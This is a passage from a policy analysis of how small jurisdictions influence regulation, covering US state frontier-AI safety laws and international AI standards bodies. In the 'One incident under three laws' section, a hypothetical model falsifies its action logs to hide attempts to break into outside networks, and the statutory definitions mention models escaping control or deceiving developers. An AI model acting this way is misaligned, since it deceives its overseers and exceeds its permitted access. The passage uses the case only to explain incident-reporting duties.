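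National law sometimes followed too. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the example of on-board diagnostics, the devices that warn a driver when emission controls fail. California required them in 1988, and Congress extended the requirement to the whole country two years later. These federal rules belong at the third level of influence.

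The same arrangement made the standards vulnerable. In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three of California's waivers as agency rules, which brought them under a law that lets Congress cancel recent rules by a simple majority. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian had concluded that the law did not apply to the waivers. Congress cancelled them anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025. According to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025), one waiver covered California's rule requiring electric cars to make up 35% of new sales in 2026 and 100% in 2035. The others covered trucks and heavy-duty engines. California and the 11 other states affected by the electric-car dispute account for 29% of US new-vehicle sales, according to ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire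 of Trump, California EV battle*.

California and ten other states sued the same day. They mainly argue that the waivers were never rules and that the cancellation violated the separation of powers and the rights of states, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* reports that the judge said at a hearing in February 2026 that some of the claims faced "a significant challenge". In July an appeals court allowed three groups representing carmakers and dealers to join the case, but it had not ruled on whether the cancellation was lawful.

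A separate lawsuit has gone better for California. The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and two in July. On 2 September, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to withdraw or correct those reclassifications while the case continues (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*, 2026). On 4 November, Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the order (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026). By then, the Senate had not voted on the newer waivers and had effectively run out of time to use the simple-majority procedure. In early November 2026, both lawsuits were still pending, and the three waivers that Congress cancelled in 2025 remained void.

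Congress made it easy for other states to copy California's standards, but those states can enforce them only while California's waiver is in force. When Congress cancels a waiver, California and every state that copied the standard lose the right to enforce it.

### California's data-breach notice law

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California government data centre and gained access to payroll records for about 265,000 state employees. The employees did not hear about it for weeks. That September California adopted a law requiring companies and state agencies to tell residents when an unauthorised person had obtained their unencrypted personal data, such as a social security number or bank details. The law took effect in July 2003.

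No other state followed California's notice law until 2005. That February, ChoicePoint, a company in Georgia that sold personal data, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. People in other states had no legal right to a notice, and state attorneys general demanded to know whether the breach had affected their residents. ChoicePoint then extended its notices to about 145,000 people across the country. More than 30 states had notice laws by the end of 2006. South Dakota and Alabama passed the last two in March 2018, so all 50 states had one within 16 years of California's law.

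The timing suggests that states were not simply imitating California, since they could have done that in 2003. They acted after voters learned from the well-known ChoicePoint case that Californians received warnings and other people did not. The case also shows that a divisible rule can still spread. ChoicePoint could easily limit its notices to Californians, and at first it did, but the difference was hard to defend in public.

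States copied the idea of California's law more faithfully than its details. Their laws set different deadlines and define personal data differently, so a company with customers across the country has to check many statutes after a breach. Businesses have asked Congress for a single national law for years, but it has not passed a general one. But no decision about California's statute can cancel the other 49. The laws seem to have had modest benefits. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that they reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%.

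### Ireland's workplace smoking ban

On 29 March 2004 Ireland, with about four million people, became the first country to ban smoking in nearly all enclosed workplaces, including pubs and restaurants. California and New York City already had similar rules for bars, but Ireland tested the idea across a whole country. Many people there expected drinkers to ignore the ban, and publicans had warned of lost business and jobs.

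Inspectors found that more than 90% of premises obeyed the ban in its first year. Researchers who measured the air in 42 Dublin pubs before and after the ban found that fine-particle pollution had fallen by about 83%.

Norway's smoking ban began in June 2004 and New Zealand's in December, but their parliaments had voted in 2003, before anyone could know how the Irish ban would work. Ireland may still have encouraged them by announcing its plan in January 2003. The case for Irish influence is much stronger in Scotland. Its first minister, Jack McConnell, had been sceptical of a full ban, but he visited Dublin in August 2004 to see how Ireland's was working and announced one for Scotland that November. The Scottish ban started in March 2006. England's followed in July 2007, after members of parliament rejected a government plan to exempt some pubs and clubs.

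By 2022 the World Health Organization counted 74 countries with comprehensive smoke-free laws. Ireland's ban was only partly responsible, because most countries had joined a tobacco treaty that requires protection from smoke, and guidelines adopted under it in 2007 called for complete indoor bans. Ireland probably sped up these laws by showing that a ban could work in pubs.

Market size hardly mattered in the spread of Ireland's smoking ban to Scotland. A pub in Dublin cannot move its customers to another country, and no tobacco company had to change its products. The Scottish government only needed to see that the ban was working, so Ireland did not need any power over Scottish pubs.

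### Malta's cryptocurrency laws

Malta, with just under half a million people, tried to attract the cryptocurrency industry instead of restraining it. In July 2018 its parliament passed three laws on cryptocurrencies and the technology behind them, which took effect that November. The laws gave companies a licensing system when most countries had no specific rules, and the government promoted Malta as "Blockchain Island". Companies had to publish detailed documents before offering a new cryptocurrency to the public and appoint an approved agent to deal with the regulator, so the rules were not especially lax.

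In March 2018 Binance, then one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, said it would move to Malta. In February 2020 Malta's financial regulator said that Binance was not authorised there or under its supervision. Most of the companies that had registered under Malta's temporary arrangements did not apply for a full licence, which they did not need to serve customers elsewhere.

The EU adopted its own regulation, MiCA, in 2023 and applied it in full from 30 December 2024. It replaced national licensing systems, including Malta's, after a transition that ended by July 2026. Like Malta's law, MiCA requires companies to publish a document about a new cryptocurrency, but both could have taken that idea from older rules on selling shares, so the similarity is weak evidence of Malta's influence. The connection is clearer in the Commission's reasons for wanting a single regulation, one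 of which was that separate national systems, including Malta's, were dividing the European market.

Malta has gained some influence under the new regime, because a licence from any member state allows a company to operate across the EU. Malta's regulator was among the first to issue these licences. In 2025 a review by the EU's securities authority found that the Maltese regulator should have examined one application more thoroughly, and regulators in France, Italy and Austria called for the EU authority to supervise the largest companies directly. A small state may attract companies that can choose their regulator, but this gives larger governments a reason to take over supervision.

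### What helps a rule spread from a small market

Researchers expect a policy's public prominence, technical complexity, cost and success to affect whether other governments adopt it, according to *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, a 2014 conference draft. In these four cases, cost, visible success and the position of the regulated companies seem to have mattered most.

The rules that spread were easy for other governments to copy. A state could enact a breach law without creating a new agency, and health inspectors who already visited pubs and restaurants could enforce new rules there. Vehicle standards take laboratories and engineers to develop, but Congress let other states adopt California's finished standards. A small government can also make its law easier to copy by publishing its tests and guidance with it.

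Visible results mattered even more. No other state copied California's breach law until the ChoicePoint case, and Scotland's first minister could judge the Irish ban by visiting a pub. Rules against rare disasters are harder to judge, because a year without a disaster may mean that the rule worked or that nothing would have happened anyway. A duty to report incidents should be easier to assess, since officials elsewhere can see what companies reported and whether anyone acted on it.

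The successful rules also applied to businesses that could not avoid them by relocating. Irish pubs could not move abroad, and a breach law applies to any company that holds residents' data, wherever its offices are. Malta's laws had little effect once the companies it wanted to attract went elsewhere. A small state that directly regulates a foreign frontier developer runs a similar risk, because the developer can withdraw its product. But other governments can still copy the law after the developer has left, if the law was in force long enough to produce results.

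## The case for local legislation: California, New York and Illinois

Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states adopted laws on the safety of frontier models, while Congress passed none. Supporters of these laws argue that a state can regulate developers without waiting for Congress, and that other governments will then copy it.

### The argument for acting first

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first of these bills, SB 1047. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology would face no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and blamed a paralysed Congress. Newsom accepted in his veto message that California might have to act alone if the federal government did not act, provided that the state relied on evidence. Two years later he signed a law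 on outside assessments of AI. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

Lawmakers in Illinois, which has no major AI developer, argued for their AI safety bill on public safety grounds. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said the state had a chance to "lead the nation", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said at the signing ceremony that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards rather than banning them or leaving them alone, the Daily Herald reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

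New York's and Illinois's laws apply to developers in California because they cover models used in the state as well as models trained there. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so it covers a San Francisco company that serves customers in Manhattan.

According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three states have already set a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". A company that faces rules in several states has its own reasons to want them alike, so this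 endorsement is better evidence that the laws are compatible than that they are strict.

Critics see the copying as the problem. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, gives the example of a 2025 California requirement that large online platforms label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

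The timing of the frontier laws partly supports this criticism. California's law had been in force for less than six months when the Illinois legislature sent its bill to the governor, and California's first yearly summary of incidents was not due until January 2027. Illinois lawmakers could therefore have learned from California only what a governor would sign and what companies would tolerate, not whether the law worked.

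### SB 1047, the bill that failed

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and versions of those models that another company had retrained for more than $10 million. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began and to be able to shut down the model, including every copy under their control. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, it would also have required a yearly outside audit.

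Besides regulating developers, SB 1047 would have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. According to experts cited by CSIS, even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, and EU legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power.

The maximum penalty depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The attorney general could seek up to 10% of that cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and $30 million.

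In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for regulating only the largest models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The objection is odd, given that the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

### The California expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics for advice: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, did not endorse any particular bill.

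Li, Chayes and Cuéllar noted that developers know far more than governments about what their models can do and have little reason to publish bad news. Tobacco and oil companies held damaging evidence about their products for years before the public saw it. The three academics therefore recommended that California require developers to disclose their safety practices, protect employees who raise concerns, collect reports of incidents and encourage outside experts to test models. They also advised against relying on computing power alone to decide whom to regulate.

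Cuéllar and other contributors later developed this reasoning with colleagues in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026). The paper describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that regulates early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. It argues that disclosure eases the dilemma because companies still design their own safety measures but must show their evidence, which public bodies can check. California's experience could then inform federal policy. Some of the group have since taken jobs with parties to the arrangement: Cuéllar at Anthropic, and another writer at the California office that receives incident reports. Their favourable view of the law should therefore be treated with some caution.

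The argument depends on states verifying what companies report, because a state that only collects what companies choose to write is trusting them without checking. Ziosi and colleagues concede that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### SB 53, the first law

Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, after the experts had reported, he added transparency requirements for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

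The law has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a model.

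"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's control.

Large developers also assess the risks of models they use only internally, and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. These assessments matter because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and the California Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, according to the Governor of California (2025).

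California lawmakers gave up several stricter provisions to pass the law. It omits the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing dangerous models. In July 2025, lawmakers added a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote, so developers need only disclose whether they used any. They also dropped a proposal to let the attorney general recommend covering smaller developers. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes lawmakers as choosing disclosure over control, on the theory that later policy will need the information.

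### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California acted, and that version was tougher. It barred developers from releasing models that posed certain severe risks and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

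Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They removed the release ban and the clause on distilled models, and replaced a threshold based on training costs with California's test of company revenue. They also reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law omits the outside audit and whistleblower protection that had appeared in earlier versions.

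New York did keep or add some things that California lacks:

- A developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident, against California's 15 days.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years that names their main owners, and must pay the cost of administering the law.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the system and can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain. It can therefore clarify details without another vote of the legislature.
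- A framework must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's experience shows that copying can weaken a rule. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on a modest version, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it. Companies could argue that California, as the country's main host of AI developers, had already found the right balance, and that a stricter law in New York would only add confusion.

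### Illinois makes audits compulsory

The Illinois law is "modeled substantially" on California's and New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. All three laws share the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten subjects that a framework must cover. Illinois took the 72-hour deadline, the fines and the disclosure statement from New York, but requires the statement every year. Its whistleblower protection and its use of the looser word "approaches" match California's law.

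Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate passed, adds an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can require the auditor's staff to read them on its premises and take no notes.

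The auditor then writes a report on whether the company substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The audit covers the company's framework, its public reports on new models and its summaries of internal risks. Incident reporting is in a separate part of the law, so the auditor has no direct duty to check whether the company reported every incident.

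Illinois also barred its own cities from regulating frontier models. Chicago therefore cannot do to Illinois what Illinois has done to Washington.

### What survived from one text to the next

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
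| Revenue test for full duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut down the model | Yes | No | No | No |
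| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Would have been January 2025, audits 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits 2028 |

(CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but the bill gives 72 hours, and so does Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).)

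Other states adopted two parts of SB 1047 after it failed in California. New York adopted the 72-hour deadline and Illinois followed, while California adopted a longer one. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law included the outside audit, but Illinois later adopted it. So a failed bill can still influence other governments, because their lawmakers can reuse the parts they are able to pass.

None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains SB 1047's shutdown duty, which CSIS describes as one of that bill's most controversial parts. The duty was also hard to apply to open-weight models. It covered only copies under the developer's control, so downloaded copies could keep running.

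### One incident under three laws

Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model, while working on the company's own software, falsified the logs of its actions to hide attempts to break into outside networks. The model was not being tested for deception at the time, and the incident injured no one.

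The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". All three laws include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That last condition leaves room for argument. If the engineers accept that morning that the condition is met, the company owes the following reports:

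1. **By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March**, it must report to New York's new office, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Each report gives the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and a short description.
2. **By Tuesday 16 March**, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

If the model had instead reached the controls of a hospital's power supply and put patients in imminent danger, all three states would have given the company until 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March to warn a suitable authority, such as the police.

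The company will probably write one report by Thursday and send it to all three states, since waiting another 12 days to file in California would gain it little. It would then be meeting the shorter deadline in California too, although California, its host state, never adopted that deadline. A company that filed nothing would risk a fine of up to $1 million in each state, if each state treated the failure as a single first violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the fines apply only to large developers.

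The public would not see these reports, because all three states exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. New York's first anonymised summary is due in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. Governments elsewhere might get the information sooner, because New York's office may pass reports to other governmental bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. A state with no frontier law and no technical staff could then receive the same warnings as New York.

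The definition also has a large gap, which the states copied from one another. If spies stole the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, the company would not have to file an incident report with any of the three states unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The EU's code, by contrast, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Audit laws and pending bills

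California has moved partway back towards audits since Illinois acted. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. McNerney presented it as carrying out a main recommendation of the 2025 expert report.

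Neither law requires developers to be audited, but they may help Illinois. Illinois's audit requirement depends on firms that understand frontier models and have no financial ties to their developers, and few such firms exist. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, AB 1405 also prohibits unregistered people and companies from auditing AI. A firm that audits a San Francisco developer for Illinois may well have to register in California as a result. In Virginia, according to the same advocacy group, a 2026 law directed a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill early in 2027.

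The two other frontier bills differ. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows California's law closely, with the same thresholds, a 15-day reporting deadline and no compulsory audit. Michigan's HB 4668, from Republican representative Sarah Lightner, would require audits and would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million on all their models over 12 months. The $5 million threshold seems aimed at cheap but capable models such as China's DeepSeek-R1. But the bill would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS found in June 2026 that the Michigan bill was not close to approval, and expected that its audit requirement might be softened or removed. By late October, neither state had joined the three with frontier laws that John Bailey counted in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

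States can also copy the idea of a safety framework for a different purpose, to make it harder for victims to sue developers. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have met those conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements.

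### Did only the easy rules pass?

CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. New York's legislature similarly found, in the act itself, that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice. If so, states have mostly been putting companies' existing practices into law.

Bailey, of the free-market institute AEI, regards this as a strength. AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The companies' existing practice also varies more than the objection implies. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A compulsory framework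 could expose the other four but would not improve their tests, because the laws set no minimum standard for testing.

The laws also make some promises enforceable. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, even if no other law required what it promised. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, CSIS noted that no authority could have compelled that choice. The state laws partly change this, because a company that had promised in its framework to withhold such a model could be fined for releasing it. But the company can rewrite the promise, and New York and Illinois then require only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

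Illinois is the best answer to the objection. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes its audit as a move from companies' reports about themselves to independent verification, and companies had helped to keep that duty out of the two earlier laws. A state without a major developer thus imposed a duty that the host state had considered and dropped. It also tried to protect the audit from a weaker national rule: a developer may follow a federal standard in place of the Illinois law only if that standard requires comparable audits. (Congress could still override the state law altogether.)

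Even so, the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework. Illinois requires stronger checks than California and New York on whether companies keep their commitments, but it doesn't require them to commit to more. No company has to hire an auditor before 2028.

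## The case for technical standards

None of the three state frontier laws sets out how to test a model, but all require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use national and international standards. If experts agreed on a standard method for checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, these laws would already require large developers to describe how they use it.

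A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to do, measure or describe something. Standards attract small governments because countries often have equal votes in the committees that write them, and a good first draft can matter more there than a large market.

### How SC 42 makes a standard

Two organisations in Geneva, ISO and IEC, publish international standards for most industries. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Since 2017 they have had a joint subcommittee for AI, called SC 42. Countries that take an active part in it are participating members, and others can observe. Under the 2026 directives of ISO/IEC (2026), a project goes through six stages:

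1. **Proposal.** A national body proposes a standard, supplies a first draft or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. The participating members usually have 12 weeks to vote. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of them must also name experts to do the work. A vote against counts only if the country gives its reasons.
2. **Preparation.** The project leader and the experts write a working draft. They act as individuals and not as national delegates, as ISO explains.
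3. **Committee.** National bodies comment on the draft for at least eight weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus. A country that keeps objecting has a right to a hearing but no veto.
4. **Enquiry.** All national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
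5. **Approval.** If the committee made technical changes after the enquiry, the national bodies vote again, under the same thresholds.
6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC correct any remaining errors and publish the standard.

The organisations cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though they can extend the limit once by up to a year. In October 2020, SC 42 approved the plan for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard on how an organisation should manage AI. The standard came out in December 2023.

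Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's in this system. If 40 national bodies vote at the enquiry stage, 11 votes against will stop a draft. But a government that wants more safety testing gains little from blocking a standard, because developers can carry on as before while none exists. A small state gains more by proposing a standard, because it can write the first draft and nominate the person who leads the drafting. It needs only four other countries to commit experts, although the proposal still has to win the vote.

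Subnational governments have no seat. California and Illinois can send experts through the American national body, ANSI, but ANSI casts the country's only vote.

### The European committee

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. Its procedure resembles SC 42's and requires a commitment from at least five members, a 12-week enquiry and an eight-week final vote. Anyone in a member country may comment during the enquiry without belonging to the national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

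Voting power, however, depends on size. Under the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a standard passes in CEN only if 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all those voting. CENELEC has its own weighting. For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a second count, limited to members under the EU's standards law, which prevails if the two results differ. Britain's standards body can therefore help to write an AI Act standard but cannot determine the final decision. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's population, so together they can block any draft in CEN, while Ireland, Malta and Luxembourg cannot.

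Winning a vote matters more in Europe than at ISO, because members of the European standards bodies normally have to adopt an approved European standard unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. They also agree not to publish competing national standards while the European one is being drafted. An EU country that wants its own approach to testing therefore has to get it into the European text.

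### How a voluntary standard comes to bind a developer

ISO standards are voluntary, but a law can change that by referring to them. Under the AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard and checks the result against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company may choose another method, but it must then prove that the method is good enough, so most companies have a strong reason to use the standard. American states can do something similar. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a legal defence to companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

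Buyers can also write a standard into their contracts, and governments are large buyers. Insurers can charge less to companies that comply, or refuse to cover those that don't. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories from the 1890s because they wanted electrical equipment tested before they insured the buildings that used it. No comparable insurer-backed laboratory exists yet for frontier models.

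A World Trade Organization agreement requires member governments to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2002, Peru used this requirement to defeat an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, because an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name. A country that helps write an international standard may therefore gain a legal argument against the rules of much larger markets. But the agreement covers goods, and people mostly use frontier models as online services, for which the trade rules on standards are weaker, so a similar case about an AI model would be much less certain.

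### The Nordic mobile telephone

The Nordic countries, with about 22 million people in 1981, shaped a technology that most of the world later used. In 1969, their state telephone administrations set up a joint group to design a mobile network that would work across borders. They published the specifications so that any manufacturer could build the equipment. The system, Nordic Mobile Telephone (NMT), opened in Sweden in October 1981 and in Norway, Denmark and Finland within months.

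Elsewhere in Europe, countries were building analogue networks that could not work together. In 1982 the Nordic and Dutch administrations proposed a common digital system, and the European association of telephone administrations created a group to design it. Its chairman was Thomas Haug, a Swedish engineer who had helped run the NMT project. In 1987 the group chose a narrowband radio design, close to what the Nordic engineers had proposed, over a broadband one that the French and German administrations favoured. The first commercial network using the resulting standard, GSM, opened in Finland in 1991, and by the mid-2000s most of the world's mobile subscribers used it.

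Europe would probably have sought a common system without the Nordic countries, since the incompatible networks were an obvious problem. GSM also depended on the large countries, whose ministers settled the dispute over the radio design, and on an EU directive that reserved frequencies for it. The Nordic countries contributed experienced engineers and a working network that others could inspect.

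The Nordic telephone administrations were better placed to set a mobile phone standard than a small state is to set one for AI safety. They owned their networks and bought the equipment, and Ericsson and Nokia were local manufacturers. Every operator also gained when another adopted the same standard, because its customers could use their phones in more places. A frontier developer gains much less from sharing a safety test with its rivals, and the test may delay a release. Singapore or Norway could write an excellent testing standard and still have no domestic developer to try it out.

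### Who wins in standards bodies

For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe. They found that European companies generally had more success than American ones in shaping ISO and IEC product standards, although the American economy was at least as strong technically. Expertise and money were necessary but did not explain the difference.

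In their explanation, ISO and IEC have little competition as makers of international standards, so companies have to get the standards they prefer adopted there. To do that, a company needs to hear about a proposal early and have a national representative who can argue for its position. European countries usually have one main standards body, which passes information between domestic industry and the international committees. American companies set standards through hundreds of competing organisations, so they often learned of an international draft late and lacked a common position. Companies that lost had to pay to change their products. In financial accounting, the United States had the advantage because it had a single strong standard-setter and Europe was divided.

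This is encouraging for small states, because a well-organised country can do better than a larger, poorly organised one. It also shows the value of getting involved before the other side has built its case. But the winners in Büthe and Mattli's study were mostly companies whose engineers knew the product and who had a national body to represent them. A small state without a frontier developer would have to find its experts in universities or public testing institutes. The American disadvantage may also be smaller in AI, because the United States provides SC 42's secretariat and its chair, Wael Diab, whose term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO.

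### What small states have done

Small states hold a few of the committee's other posts. In the November 2024 list (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), David Filip of Ireland is convener of the working group on trustworthiness, which handles subjects such as bias and robustness, and Ireland provides the group's secretariat. Martina Paul of Switzerland leads a joint working group. Canada, the United States, Japan and China run the other four main groups, and most of the joint groups have leaders from larger countries such as Britain, Italy and France.

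Editors, who turn the experts' decisions into text, show a similar pattern. In October 2019 SC 42 reappointed editors for 13 projects. Ireland had one, on the architecture of big data systems, and Sweden had one, on ethical and societal concerns. Britain had three, and the United States and Germany had two each.

An officer's nationality can be a poor guide to whose interests they know best. Ding, Triolo and Sacks pointed out in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) that the committee's American chair then worked for Huawei. ISO and IEC also require project leaders and editors to set national positions aside. A post gives a country early information and some say over the order of work, but its holder cannot simply write in the home government's preferences.

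Singapore built its own testing framework, AI Verify, which it launched in 2022, and made the software freely available in 2023. A company uses it to test its own system against 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. The company answers questions about its procedures and supports its answers with documents, then runs technical tests, for example to see whether a model makes more errors for one group of people than another. The software produces a report but does not set a pass mark. The first version could test models that classify or predict, such as one that scores loan applications, but not chatbots. Singapore added a separate toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024.

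In October 2023 Singapore and NIST published a mapping between AI Verify and the American risk management framework. It matches items in the two documents, so a company can reuse evidence it gathered for Singapore in the United States. A mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 followed. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean university, presents AI Verify as part of the country's role as a "norm-setter". The mappings are weak evidence for that because neither changed the American or the international text, although AI Verify came out before both. They make Singapore's framework easier to use, and they probably gave its officials regular contact with the people who write the larger ones. On the four levels of influence, this is closer to being consulted than to having a text copied.

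### Cost, company staff and delay

Taking part in one standards project is fairly cheap. Suppose an expert costs €150,000 a year, spends a fifth of their time on a standard for three years, and travels to six plenary meetings at €4,000 each. The total is €114,000. Following JTC 21 and all of SC 42's working groups would cost many times that, and a small country may not have enough specialists even if it can pay for them. Large companies can send several people and keep them there for years. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies employed more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified.

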